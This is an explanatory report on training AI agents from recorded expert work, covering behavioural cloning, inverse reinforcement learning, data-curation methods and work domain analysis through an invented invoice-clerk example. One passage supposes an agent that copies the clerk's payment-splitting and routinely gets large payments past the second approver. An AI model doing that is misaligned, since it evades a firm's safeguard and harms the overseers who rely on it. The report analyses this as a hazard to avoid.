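# Telling an expert's intent from an expert's habits in recorded demonstrations of work

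## What a recording of expert work contains

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by taking actions, which on a computer include clicking, typing, opening files and sending messages. One way to build an agent is to record people who already do the work and train a model on the recordings. Each recording of a person doing a task is called a demonstration. For a robot, it may be the path of an arm that a person steers by hand. For office work, it is usually a log of clicks and keystrokes, with screenshots.

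A demonstration includes both what the task requires and what the person does out of habit, and the log doesn't distinguish the two. An agent trained on it can learn both. The problem predates AI agents. Human-factors researchers, who study people at work to design equipment, procedures and training, have spent decades on knowledge elicitation, which covers all systematic methods of getting experts to reveal what they know and how they decide. They mostly wanted to train other people or design tools for them. How well their methods work for training models is a newer question.

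### How an agent learns from a demonstration

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in a given situation, and in practice it is usually a trained model. Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to get a policy from demonstrations, trains it to predict the demonstrator's next action.

The developer cuts the recording into pairs, each made up of a situation (the screen, the instruction for the task, perhaps the last few actions) and the action that followed, such as a click on a certain button. Given a situation, the model assigns a probability to each available action. Suppose the person clicked "Approve" and the model gave that click a probability of 0.2. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise that probability, and does the same for every other pair, often many times over. If π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model, called the policy, gives to the person's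 action *a* in situation *s*, training looks for the policy that maximizes the sum of log π(*a* | *s*) over all recorded pairs. When the agent is later given a new screen, it takes an action to which the policy gives a high probability.

The sum has no term for whether the work came out right. Developers can throw away recordings of failed attempts, but a successful recording still includes every unnecessary step the person took. The sum also gives more weight to frequent actions. An action the person takes every time contributes many pairs, while a precaution needed twice a year contributes hardly any, so a policy that never takes the precaution can still predict the recordings very well.

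### Why firms now record professionals

In April 2026, Meta began installing recording software on the work computers of its US staff. Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), based on internal memos, reported that the tool, called the Model Capability Initiative, runs on work-related apps and websites and captures mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional snapshots of the screen. According to one memo, Meta's models struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and employees could help "simply by doing their daily work".

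Meta wanted agents to do more than operate dropdown menus. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote to staff that he wanted agents to "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them, Reuters reported. It hardly matters whose mouse movements an agent learns dropdown menus from, but an agent in that role needs to get right the parts of a colleague's routine on which the job depends.

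Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for recording skilled staff at a meeting on 30 April 2026. In leaked audio quoted by Common Dreams, he told employees that models "learn from watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average considerably more intelligent than the people a firm could otherwise get to do such tasks. For coding, he said, Meta could have its own engineers build tools and solve problems for the models to learn from, which competitors without thousands of strong engineers could not do. This is a sensible argument about the quality of the work, but strong engineers also have habits, and recordings of their work include them.

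Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) relays a 22 April report in The Verge that Bosworth told an employee nobody could opt out of the recording on a company laptop. More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition against it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). In June Meta let staff pause the tool for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks. On 22 June it halted the programme because anyone in the company could read sensitive employee data, reportedly including private conversations and performance records, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). By mid-September Meta had not restarted the programme or explained whether the data ever trained a model. It indicated that participation would be optional if the programme resumed.

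The pause button affects what the recordings contain as well as people's privacy. If people pause the recorder whenever something sensitive is on the screen, the recordings will tend to lack the moments when they handle passwords, bank accounts and personal files, which are often the moments when a professional takes the most care.

Other firms buy expertise by the hour. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in August 2026, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), up from about $2 million a day in January (Fortune, 2026). By October, recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour to help train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

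Much of this paid work doesn't produce demonstrations. According to Fortune, Mercor's contractors grade a model's attempt at a financial memo or a legal brief against a rubric, a detailed list of what a good answer should contain. Roytburg (2026) mentions in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* that in January OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors, through the data firm Handshake AI, for real slide decks and spreadsheets from their previous jobs, with the confidential parts removed. A finished spreadsheet shows what someone produced but very little of how they produced it. Some contract jobs do ask for demonstrations, in which the worker carries out a set task in professional software while recording the screen and narrating.

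### An invented case: the invoice clerk

In this invented example, an accounts clerk approves her firm's supplier invoices. Software of the kind Meta used logs her clicks and keystrokes and takes occasional screenshots. She handles 200 invoices in a month, and six things recur in how she works.

| Step | What the recording holds | What may lie behind the step |
|---|---|---|
| (a) She checks the bank details on the invoice against the supplier's file | Two windows, one after the other | A forged invoice could carry a thief's account number |
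| (b) She telephones the supplier if the details have changed | A gap of a few minutes | She wants to hear from the supplier that the change is real |
| (c) She copies the total into a private spreadsheet | Every keystroke | Perhaps a guard against paying twice, perhaps nothing any longer |
| (d) She adds her initials to the file name | Every keystroke | Personal filing, or a sign to colleagues of who approved the invoice |
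| (e) She splits a payment above her approval limit in two | Two payments, each under the limit | The supplier gets the money without the wait for a second approver |
| (f) She releases payments only after 3 p.m. | The time of each release | Perhaps a bank deadline, perhaps the shape of her day |

Suppose three of the 200 invoices carry changed bank details. The recordings then contain 200 sets of initials and three telephone calls, which appear only as silence. The log doesn't show whether the expert dialled the number in the supplier's file or the one on the suspicious invoice, which might well belong to the thief.

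### Intent, habit and the overlaps between them

The clerk's intent is the set of goals and constraints that her actions serve, whether or not she can state them. Her goal is for the right supplier to get the right sum on time. A constraint is a limit set by physics, law, policy or purpose that any acceptable way of doing the work must respect. Her approval limit is a policy constraint, which exists because the firm wants a second person to look at large payments. A task-relevant step, such as the bank check in (a), is one whose removal or change would make the result worse or break a constraint.

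A habit is an action that a familiar situation triggers and that persists when its reason is gone. An idiosyncrasy is a feature of one person's way of working that does not affect the result. Because habit concerns only what triggers an action, a habitual action can still matter to the result. After ten years, the clerk probably checks bank details out of habit, without deciding to, and she might well continue for months after the accounting system had begun to make the comparison for her. Until then, her check is the step that stops a payment to a thief.

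The clerk's private spreadsheet is harder to classify as intent or habit, because a habit can serve a purpose that its owner has forgotten. She may have started it when an older accounting system didn't warn of duplicate invoices, and since forgotten why. If the current system does warn of them, the spreadsheet is a leftover. Otherwise, it may be the only place where a second invoice for the same delivery would show up, even though she would sincerely say that she just likes to keep track.

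Odd steps can also be essential. To an observer, the wait until 3 p.m. looks like a preference, and it may be just that if she has meetings until then. It may also reflect a bank deadline. If the bank stops sending same-day payments at three, any payment she releases after that leaves the account the next morning, so she has the rest of the afternoon to recall a mistake. The time stamps would be the same whether she was waiting for the deadline or was in meetings.

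Splitting large payments is different because nobody needs to look for a hidden reason. The clerk does it on purpose, and the supplier gets paid. It is a workaround, a practised way past an obstacle or rule in the official procedure. Some workarounds are harmless. If a form requires a tax number that a foreign supplier does not have, the clerk may type a row of zeros. But splitting payments evades one of the firm's own safeguards. An agent that learned (e) would get large payments past the second approver every time, at whatever volume the firm gave it. So knowing that an expert meant to do something does not settle whether an agent should do it too.

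If nobody uses the clerk's initials, typing them is a personal habit, and it is harmless while she is the one doing it. But an agent that copied the habit would mark approvals with her initials when she had never given them.

### Two opposite errors

One mistake in turning a month of the clerk's recorded work into training data is to copy the clerk's habits. The agent might then fill in a spreadsheet that nobody reads, hold payments until three for no reason, or sign files with somebody else's initials. A reviewer who watches the agent can at least see the unnecessary step and ask about it.

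The opposite error is discarding a step whose purpose nobody saw. A developer tidying the recordings might cut the few minutes of silence in (b) as idle time, and the agent would then approve invoices with changed bank details without a call. The agent would be faster, and its payments would be correct until a forged invoice arrived, so for most of the year the cut would look like an improvement.

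Guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely. A developer who keeps everything the clerk did loses nothing useful but also trains the agent to split payments. A developer who keeps only what the written procedure prescribes removes the split payments and the initials but may also lose the spreadsheet that catches duplicates and the wait that leaves time to recall a mistake. To do better, the developer has to find out what individual steps are for, and observed behaviour alone only partly shows this.

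### The order of the work

The developer first describes the purpose of paying suppliers and the limits that apply, such as the approval limit and any deadline set by the bank, without reference to how a particular clerk does the work. The developer then uses this description to choose whom to record and to make sure the recordings include rare cases, such as a supplier who has just changed banks.

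The clerk then goes back over a difficult invoice in an interview. The interviewer asks, among other things, about cues, which are things the expert notices that change what she does, such as a new account number that prompts her to telephone. Her answers may be incomplete or mistaken, so the next step is to compare her with other clerks, who may all wait until three even though they keep no spreadsheet. If doubt remains, a test can change the situation, for instance by moving the bank's deadline in a practice system to see whether she changes her timing to match. After this, the developer marks each recorded step with a reason and whether the agent should copy it. Finally, the developer trains the agent and checks which of the clerk's steps it has learned.

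## What can be learned from the recordings alone

A developer can learn from a month of recordings how often the clerk takes each step, in what order, how long she spends on it and what is on her screen as she does it. Her reasons are harder to recover, because very different reasons can lead to the same clicks.

### One frequency, many explanations

Suppose the clerk makes two checks on every invoice. She compares the bank details with the supplier's file (A) and the total with the purchase order (B), and in 95% of sessions she does A before B. She may do A first because there is little point in checking the total on a forged invoice, or just because she was taught to do the checks in that order.

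A logistic choice model, a standard way to describe a choice between two options, leaves room for both:

P(A first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β*v* + *b*)))

Here *v*, the value of the order, is how much better the work comes out when the clerk does A first. The sensitivity β is how strongly the clerk responds to such differences. The personal bias *b* is any tendency to do A first that doesn't depend on the result. Rearranging the formula gives β*v* + *b* = ln(P / (1 − P)), which for 95% is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94.

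The recordings fix only this sum, so every row below fits them equally well.

| β*v* | *b* | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2.94 | 0 | She does A first entirely because it improves the work |
| 0 | 2.94 | The order makes no difference, and she does A first out of habit |
| 5.00 | −2.06 | The order matters a great deal, and something personal pulls her the other way |
| −1.00 | 3.94 | B first would be better, but her habit wins |

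More recordings make the estimate of the sum more precise but don't separate its terms. The standard error of the 2.94 estimate is about 0.32 after 200 sessions and about 0.03 after 20,000. The product β*v is also ambiguous, because a careless clerk in a job where the order matters a lot behaves just like a careful clerk in a job where it matters a little.

Behavioural cloning avoids the question because it uses only the 95% figure. The cloned agent will do A first about 95% of the time whichever row is true. This does no harm if the second row is true, but if the last row is true, the agent has learned a mistake.

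### Inferring the goal behind the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goals that would explain an expert's behaviour. These goals are written as a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number for how good it is. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the developer supplies the reward function and the computer searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of the field by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), distinguishes learning how an expert solves a task from learning why the expert acts that way.

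A typical procedure starts with a guess at the reward function. The computer predicts how a person with those goals would behave, compares the prediction with the recordings, and adjusts the guess until the two match. The prediction requires a behavioural model, a formula that turns goals into actions. In the simplest model, the person always takes the best action. Another model, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes. In it, she takes each action *a* with a probability proportional to exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)), where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward she can expect after taking *a* in situation *s*.

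With only two actions, Boltzmann rationality is the logistic model above with the bias *b* set to zero. Applied to the clerk, it attributes the whole 2.94 to the value of the order. It gives a single answer from the recordings because it assumes in advance that habit has no effect.

Whether that is a problem depends on what the reward function is for. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that developers who only want a good imitation don't need the inferred goals to be the person's real ones, as long as those goals help the agent perform. Someone who wants to know what the person was trying to do, such as a developer deciding which of the clerk's steps to keep, does need the real goals.

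### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved how little an observer can infer about a person's preferences from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which represents how she turns wants into actions, including all her biases. Applying the planner to the reward gives her policy, *p*(*R*) = π. They assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly, so the result does not depend on a shortage of data.

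Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. This is because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

Scientists usually choose among competing explanations by preferring a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this approach, measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They found that some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. In one, the clerk acts without wanting anything, so everything she does is habit. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does, down to typing her initials, so everything is intent. In a third, she wants the opposite of everything she does and reliably picks the action she likes least.

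These explanations are short because each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few instructions. No explanation can be much shorter, since every explanation must reproduce the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally, without proof, that a sensible explanation has to include more, such as which mistakes the clerk makes, how often, and how strongly each bias affects her. They do show that any sensible explanation has a counterpart of similar length in which the clerk wants the opposite and is bad at getting it. All of this assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could always design one in which the right explanation is short.

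People still work out each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions about what others want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions and say that nobody can learn them from observation alone. For example, anyone reading the clerk's log assumes that she would rather not pay a thief.

Under the theorem, a developer can still use what the firm already knows about its purposes. But that knowledge has to come from outside the log, and recording more demonstrations can't replace it.

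### Assumptions about human error

Researchers have tried to supply the missing knowledge by building realistic mistakes into the behavioural model, such as overvaluing immediate rewards or avoiding risk. This helps with errors that psychologists have measured across many people. But if the clerk's liking for A before B is a habit, it is particular to her, and no published experiment gives a value for her *b*.

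The behavioural model will therefore always be somewhat wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly which errors the common models tolerate. Boltzmann rationality is fairly robust: it leads to a reward function with the correct best actions if, and only if, the person's most frequent action in every situation is the best one. If a clerk does the right thing 60% of the time in every situation, the inferred reward will still favour the right actions. But if doing B first is better and she does A first in 95% of sessions, the inferred reward will favour doing A first. The model that assumes people always take the best action tolerates no departure from that assumption.

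Random slips can therefore be common without distorting the inferred intent, but a dominant habit that runs against the expert's intent is enough to make the inference unreliable. This is a problem for anyone recording professionals, because they rarely slip and have firm routines.

A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures how far the inferred reward can be from the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means that the two rank all policies the same way, and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. The paper shows that no common behavioural model can guarantee an error below 0.5 if the developer's figure for the discount rate, which sets how much less a person cares about a reward that comes later, is even slightly wrong.

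The clerk example shows why. Suppose a reward function gives her a bonus when an invoice joins the pile of checked invoices and takes it back, adjusted for the delay, when the invoice leaves. The bonus cancels out, so it doesn't affect her behaviour, and nobody can tell from the recordings whether it is there. But if the developer has the discount rate slightly wrong, the bonus no longer cancels exactly. Because the bonus can be any size, what remains can outweigh her real goal.

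These are worst cases, and developers can exclude some of them by considering only plausible reward functions. According to Skalse and Abate's longer 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues (2021) found in experiments that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Developers can also learn the behavioural model from data, though Shah and colleagues (2019) ran into serious practical difficulties when they tried this.

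A developer can also add demonstrators. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) considers a case where the developer knows that one expert is optimal and knows how far, at most, each of the others falls short. The method keeps only the candidate reward functions that fit all of these facts. If a second clerk does the two checks in random order, and the firm knows that her results are almost as good, this rules out any reward function on which the order matters greatly. The firm has to judge her results itself, because the recordings show only her behaviour.

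Recordings of varied situations also help, since a person with a purpose should change what she does when the purpose requires it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that if she always acts optimally, watching her in enough different environments would answer the important questions about her goals, but it might not if she could be irrational in unknown ways.

### Treating departures as noise

Many developers don't need a full account of a person's goals, only an algorithm that keeps the good parts of the recordings and drops the rest. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists "What should we imitate?" among the basic questions of the field and notes that recordings include unnecessary motions, which a robot should not copy. Any algorithm that separates the good parts from the rest has to treat some actions as departures from the task, and which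 actions it treats this way determines whether it keeps the expert's habits. Researchers have tested the algorithms below on robots, simulated worlds and chess, so we can only infer how well they would work on recordings of an accounts clerk.

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, start from a pool of recordings by people of unknown skill. Their algorithm, ILEED, knows who made each recording but not who is good. It gives each person *i* a skill level between 0 and 1 in each situation *s*:

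ρ(*s*, *i*) = σ(⟨*f*(*s*), ω*ᵢ*⟩)

The list of numbers *f*(*s*) describes which abilities the situation calls for, and ω*ᵢ* describes how much of each ability the person has. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives a score, which the function σ squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. The person then acts according to a mixture:

π*ᵢ*(*a* | *s*) = ρ π\*(*a* | *s*) + (1 − ρ) / |*A*|

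where π\* is the best policy and |*A*| is the number of available actions. Someone with a skill of 1 follows the best policy, and someone with a skill of 0 picks actions at random. The algorithm estimates everyone's skill and the best policy together, by looking for the combination that makes the recordings most probable.

ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. In its most striking result, it learned from three simulated demonstrators, each expert at one of three small tasks and acting almost entirely at random in the other two. The trained policy scored 0.70, while the best single demonstrator scored 0.44. Of the four experiments, only this one modeled skill as varying by situation. In the other three, letting skill vary did not improve performance, so each person was given a single skill level.

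In the simulations, the demonstrators' mistakes were random, as in the formula. The gain was smaller on human data, which are a harder test. On a task in which people steered a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod, policies trained with ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the best alternative method.

The formula can score a consistent habit as random choice. Suppose three clerks do A first in 95% of their sessions and a fourth does B first in 95% of hers, with the same number of sessions each and no other differences between them. The best fit is then a policy of always doing A first. The three clerks get a skill of 0.9, because 0.9 + 0.1/2 = 0.95. The fourth gets a skill of 0, as if she were tossing a coin, because the formula can't represent a person who reliably does something else. The calculation doesn't take into account which order is better for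 the firm, so if B is better, the algorithm discards the recordings of the only clerk who usually gets it right.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) removes part of this limitation by giving each person a bias as well as a level of randomness. Person *i* acts on the reward θ + ε*ᵢ*, where θ represents the true goals and ε*ᵢ* her deviation from them. A precision β*ᵢ* sets how consistently she acts on that reward. This is close to the logistic model of the clerk, with ε*ᵢ* as her personal bias. In the paper's model, the fourth clerk can count as steady but different.

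A habit that all the clerks share is still a problem. The recordings depend only on the sum θ + ε*ᵢ*, so moving a shared habit from everyone's deviation into the true goals doesn't change the fit. Beliaev and Pedarsani note that the best solution is not unique. Their update rules tend to put a shared habit among the goals. If ten clerks have an identical habit, and all the estimates start at zero and use the same step size, then θ moves ten times as fast as any one clerk's ε*ᵢ* and ends up with ten elevenths of the habit.

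### Hidden intents and irrelevant segments

Other algorithms learn from the differences between demonstrations. *IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) addresses tasks that people can complete in several equally good ways, such as clearing blocks off a table in any order. In its model, each action depends on the situation and on a hidden intent, for instance to fetch the red block next. The algorithm estimates the intent behind each recorded step, trains a policy on these estimates, uses the policy to improve them, and repeats.

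This works well when the intents are clear-cut. In a task with three landmarks to visit in any order, behavioural cloning scored −7.1, because the demonstrators did contradictory things in the same place. IDIL scored 20.6 and the expert 22.3. With the true intents supplied for a fifth of the recordings, IDIL identified the current landmark 93% of the time. Its accuracy was 60% on recordings of real people moving boxes to a truck, where random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

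Seo and Unhelkar use the word "intent" to include a person's preferred way of doing a task. If the result doesn't depend on the order of the blocks, starting with the red one is an idiosyncrasy in this report's sense. IDIL could learn that one clerk starts with the bank details and another with the total, and could imitate either. It has no step for checking whether the choice matters, and the developer must list the possible intents in advance. A habit that all the clerks always follow would become part of the policy for every intent.

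*Extraneousness-Aware Imitation Learning* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2022) deals with whole stretches of irrelevant behaviour, such as a cook wiping away sweat while cutting potatoes. Methods built to filter out random noise may miss this behaviour because it isn't random. The paper's algorithm lines up several videos of the same task by matching moments of similar progress. It looks for the closest match to each video in the others, and removes stretches with no match before training.

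On a simulated stirring task, this raised the success rate to 83%, from 55% with behavioural cloning. The gains on two simpler tasks were 8 and 13 percentage points. For these tests, Zheng and colleagues inserted the irrelevant stretches themselves at random moments, so the same interruption was unlikely to appear at the same point in every video.

The algorithm therefore treats whatever the other recordings lack as a departure. That rule is reasonable for sweat but bad for the clerk's telephone calls. She made three calls in 200 invoices, so most of the recordings contain nothing to match them with, and the algorithm would probably discard them. It would keep her initials, which appear at the same point in all 200. Adding recordings of other clerks in the office would not change this if they all typed initials too.

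### Choosing demonstrations by their quality

More recent work has largely moved from modelling people to scoring data. Developers have a practical reason for this. DROID, a collection of 76,000 robot demonstrations from 13 institutions, made a robot model called OpenVLA perform worse, and its developers had to reduce DROID's share of the training data. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, cite this case and propose to score each demonstration by how much it contributes to the quantity

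*I*(*S*; *A*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *S*)

where *H*(*A*) measures how varied the actions are overall and *H*(*A* | *S*) how unpredictable they are once the situation is known. A good demonstration, on this measure, contains many different actions, each of which follows predictably from its situation. The scores agreed well with those of human experts, and training on the better demonstrations improved results on a standard set of robot tasks by 5–10%.

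Hejna and colleagues wanted predictable behaviour because it is easier for a model to learn, but a steady habit also scores well on predictability. If a clerk does A first in 95% of sessions, the unpredictability of that choice is 0.29 bits. For a clerk who varies the order evenly, it is 1 bit. If the second clerk varies it for no reason, the filter is correct to rank the first higher. But she may be responding to something the log doesn't contain, such as a colleague's warning about a supplier.

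Hejna and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a person steering a robot can see an object that is hidden from the robot's cameras. They consider it an advantage that the measure gives such demonstrations a lower score, because a policy cannot learn to respond to something it cannot observe. That is reasonable for an agent that will only ever have the camera's view. But a developer who wants to understand expert work would do better to treat an unpredictable choice as a sign that the recording is missing a cue, and to ask the expert about it.

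Other methods score data by its effect on the trained model. They use influence functions, which estimate how the model would change if one training example counted for more or less, without retraining it each time. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) applies them to single steps, scoring each recorded step by its largest influence on any one step in a separate validation set. Earlier approaches averaged the influence over all the validation steps. Averaged over 200 invoices, the influence of a rare action such as a telephone call would almost vanish, but under the new rule the call could score highly if the validation set contained a similar one. The clerk's initials would score well too, since the validation set consists of recorded behaviour and would be full of them.

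*CUPID* (2025) comes closest to testing whether the result depends on what the demonstrator did. It estimates how each demonstration affects the trained policy's performance when the policy acts by itself, and keeps the demonstrations that help most. A habit that makes the policy fail should therefore count against the recordings that contain it, even if every demonstrator shares it. This takes more than the recordings, because the developer has to run the policy and score what it does. The method also gives each demonstration a single score, even if it contains both a bad habit and a vital check.

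What looks helpful then depends on the test and the scoring. If the agent earns a point whenever a supplier gets paid, recordings in which the clerk splits a large payment to avoid the second approver will look helpful. The telephone calls will look useless unless the test includes forged invoices, and the developer will think to include them only after learning what the calls are for.

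## Mapping the work before recording it: work domain analysis

Before recording the clerk, a developer can learn what many of her steps are for by studying the job itself. One method is work domain analysis, in which an analyst maps a workplace's purposes, functions and resources without reference to any one worker's procedure. A map of the invoice office would include confirming that an account belongs to the supplier, even if no clerk there had ever telephoned to check.

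### Where the method came from

The method grew out of Denmark's plans for nuclear power. In the early 1960s, Jens Rasmussen's group at the Risø National Laboratory was studying the reliability of reactor equipment. As Naikar (2011) recounts in *Cognitive Work Analysis*, the group found that accidents still happened even with extremely reliable hardware. It then analysed 29 cases from the nuclear industry and 100 from air transport. Human error accounted for about three quarters of these accidents and arose when workers faced situations that the designers had not foreseen and no procedure covered. In nearly all cases, the workers could have coped if they had known what state the system was in.

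Rasmussen's group took this to mean that people need information about the system they work in, so that they can adapt when the procedure no longer fits. In the 1970s the group studied how technicians find faults in electronic equipment, partly to learn how to represent a system in a way that suits human problem-solving and doesn't depend on any particular event. Kim Vicente, of the University of Toronto, published an influential account of the approach in 1999. His account makes work domain analysis the first of five phases in a framework called cognitive work analysis. The later phases deal with tasks, strategies, the division of work and workers' abilities.

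### Three ways to model a job

Vicente distinguished three kinds of model. A descriptive model shows how people do the work, a normative model prescribes how they should do it, and a formative model specifies only the requirements that any acceptable way of working must meet. Work domain analysis produces a formative model.

A descriptive model of the clerk's job would include the split payments, because she makes them. The firm's written procedure is a normative model, which rules out split payments but also leaves out her spreadsheet. In a formative model, the analyst would write that the money must reach the real supplier and that a second person must see any payment above the limit. The clerk could check the bank details and the total in either order.

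Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005), in *Work Domain Analysis*, illustrate the difference with a home. Someone who watches a family come and go for a week will see them use the front door, but may not learn that they climb through a window when they forget their keys, if that doesn't happen that week. An analyst who marks the doors and windows on a plan of the home records both ways in.

Recordings of work are descriptive, so they have the same gap. In *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis*, Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt (1990) argued that designers of information systems could not start from existing procedures, because modern jobs required people to improvise as conditions changed. They were writing about systems for people to use, but an agent in the same job would face the same changing conditions.

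### Setting the boundary and choosing sources

Naikar and her co-authors divide the procedure into nine steps. The analyst first decides what the map is for and how much time and money are available, because these determine how detailed the map should be. To judge the clerk's steps, the analyst needs to know what the accounting software can do but not how its buttons work.

The analyst next decides where to draw the boundary of the work domain. The usual advice is to draw it around things that strongly affect one another or exchange a lot of information. Something outside will always affect what is inside, so the choice is partly one of convenience, but it affects which actions look like mere habits. If the analyst leaves the firm's auditors outside the boundary, the clerk's initials will look useless even if the auditors rely on them.

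The analyst then works out whether physical laws or human rules set most of the limits, and lists possible sources of information. Documents come first because they take little effort to consult. Policy and planning papers help most with purposes, training manuals with functions, and technical manuals with equipment. But Naikar and colleagues warn that documents tend to describe how a system works or should work, and rarely state the constraints behind it.

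Workers in a long-established workplace follow familiar routines and may no longer think about the constraints that shaped those routines. The reasons they give for their actions may even have little to do with why the system's designers set it up as they did. Naikar and colleagues therefore recommend also asking managers and policy makers, who know why the rules exist, and engineers, who know everything the tools can do. For the invoice office, the analyst might talk to the finance director, an auditor, the bank and the company that supplies the accounting software.

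The analyst drafts the map from these sources, fills the gaps with interviews and closer observation, and reviews the result with experts. Finally, the analyst checks the map against situations that were not used to build it.

### The five levels

The map usually has five levels, together called the abstraction hierarchy. *Supporting Decision-Making About Patient Mobility in the Intensive Care Unit*, a work domain analysis of nurses' work, gives a plain question for each level. The table below adapts these questions and adds entries from Naikar and colleagues' map of a home.

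| Level | Question | Entry for a home |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Why does the place exist? | Well-being |
| Values and priorities | How do people know that it is achieving its purposes? | Income exceeds expenses; chores take limited time |
| Functions | What has to happen there? | Meals |
| Processes | What can the resources do? | Store, prepare and cook food |
| Physical resources | What is there to work with? | The kitchen and its contents |

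Each entry has links to the levels above and below. The analyst follows a link upward to answer "why" and downward to answer "how". The links from meals lead down to cooking and then to a stove, a microwave or an oven. They lead up to the household budget and the time spent on chores, and from there to well-being. An entry can have several links in each direction, and they can conflict. For instance, cooking at home saves money but takes more time than buying a meal.

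Two conventions keep procedures out of the map. Entries are general categories, so the analyst writes "cooking" rather than "boiling pasta". They also describe what is available, so the map includes a fireplace as a source of warmth but not the act of lighting it. An analyst following these conventions would include the clerk's telephone but not her calls.

Most maps also have a second dimension, which runs from the whole system down to its parts, such as from a house to its kitchen to the dishwasher. Analysts rarely fill in every combination of the two dimensions. People tend to think about the purposes of the whole system and the physical details of single parts, so those combinations are usually the most useful.

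### A map of the invoice office

A small map of the invoice office might look like this. Every row serves the same purpose of paying what the firm owes and obeying the law. Reading a row from left to right shows how the office achieves something, and reading from right to left shows why it has something.

| Value or priority | Function | Process | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the real supplier gets the money | Confirming the payee | Storing known account details; reaching someone the firm already knows | Supplier's file; telephone |
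| The firm pays each bill once | Detecting duplicates | Comparing a new invoice with earlier ones | Accounting system; any list of past totals |
| Two people see every large payment | Authorizing payments | Sending payments above a limit to a second approver | Approval software |
| Suppliers get their money on time | Releasing payments | Sending money to suppliers' accounts | Bank connection |
| Someone can undo a mistake | Releasing payments | Recalling a payment before it leaves | Bank connection |
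| An auditor can see who approved what | Keeping records | Storing the approver's login with each payment | Accounting system |

### Sorting the clerk's steps

The developer can now look for the function each recorded step performs. Comparing the bank details with the supplier's file, for example, helps confirm the payee. If nothing else in the office does the same job, the step is task-relevant and the agent should copy it.

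The telephone call serves the same function, and the map helps show which part of the call matters. The call is useful because it can reach someone the firm already knows. Dialling the number on a suspicious invoice doesn't do that. The agent could either call the supplier or write to the address on file, as long as both would bring a reliable answer in time.

The clerk's initials aren't linked to any purpose in the map. The accounting system already stores her login, so an auditor doesn't need the initials. They are a candidate habit, which means the developer has found no purpose for them yet.

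For the spreadsheet, the answer depends on whether the accounting system would catch a second invoice for the same delivery. The software supplier can settle this without anyone asking the clerk.

The clerk's wait until 3 p.m. shows that a step can serve a purpose other than the one the person taking it has in mind. If the bank's terms confirm a same-day deadline at three, the wait gives the firm time to undo a mistake. It also makes suppliers wait a night longer. The firm has to decide whether it cares more about being able to undo mistakes or about paying suppliers sooner, and the agent should follow that decision.

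Splitting a large payment serves the purpose of paying suppliers on time but violates the value of having two people see every large payment. Harmful workarounds typically serve a purpose while violating a value, so a developer who stops at the first purpose a step serves will miss them. The developer needs to check each step against all the values on the map.

The order of steps is harder to judge because the map doesn't include sequence. It can't show whether the clerk should check the bank details before the total. The later phases of cognitive work analysis, which cover tasks and strategies, are better suited to that question.

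Most of the evidence for the method comes from interface design, and Rasmussen and Vicente did not develop it to sort recordings. Naikar reports that controlled experiments found that displays based on the approach can lead to better performance than existing ones. This suggests that the maps contain information operators need. Analysts have also used the framework to define training needs for fighter aircraft and to design teams, and *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (2025) applies it to how children use such agents. Naikar notes that the uses beyond interface design lack empirical evaluation. Any claim about how well a map would sort an expert's recorded steps is therefore an extrapolation from work on helping people.

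### Workarounds in hospitals

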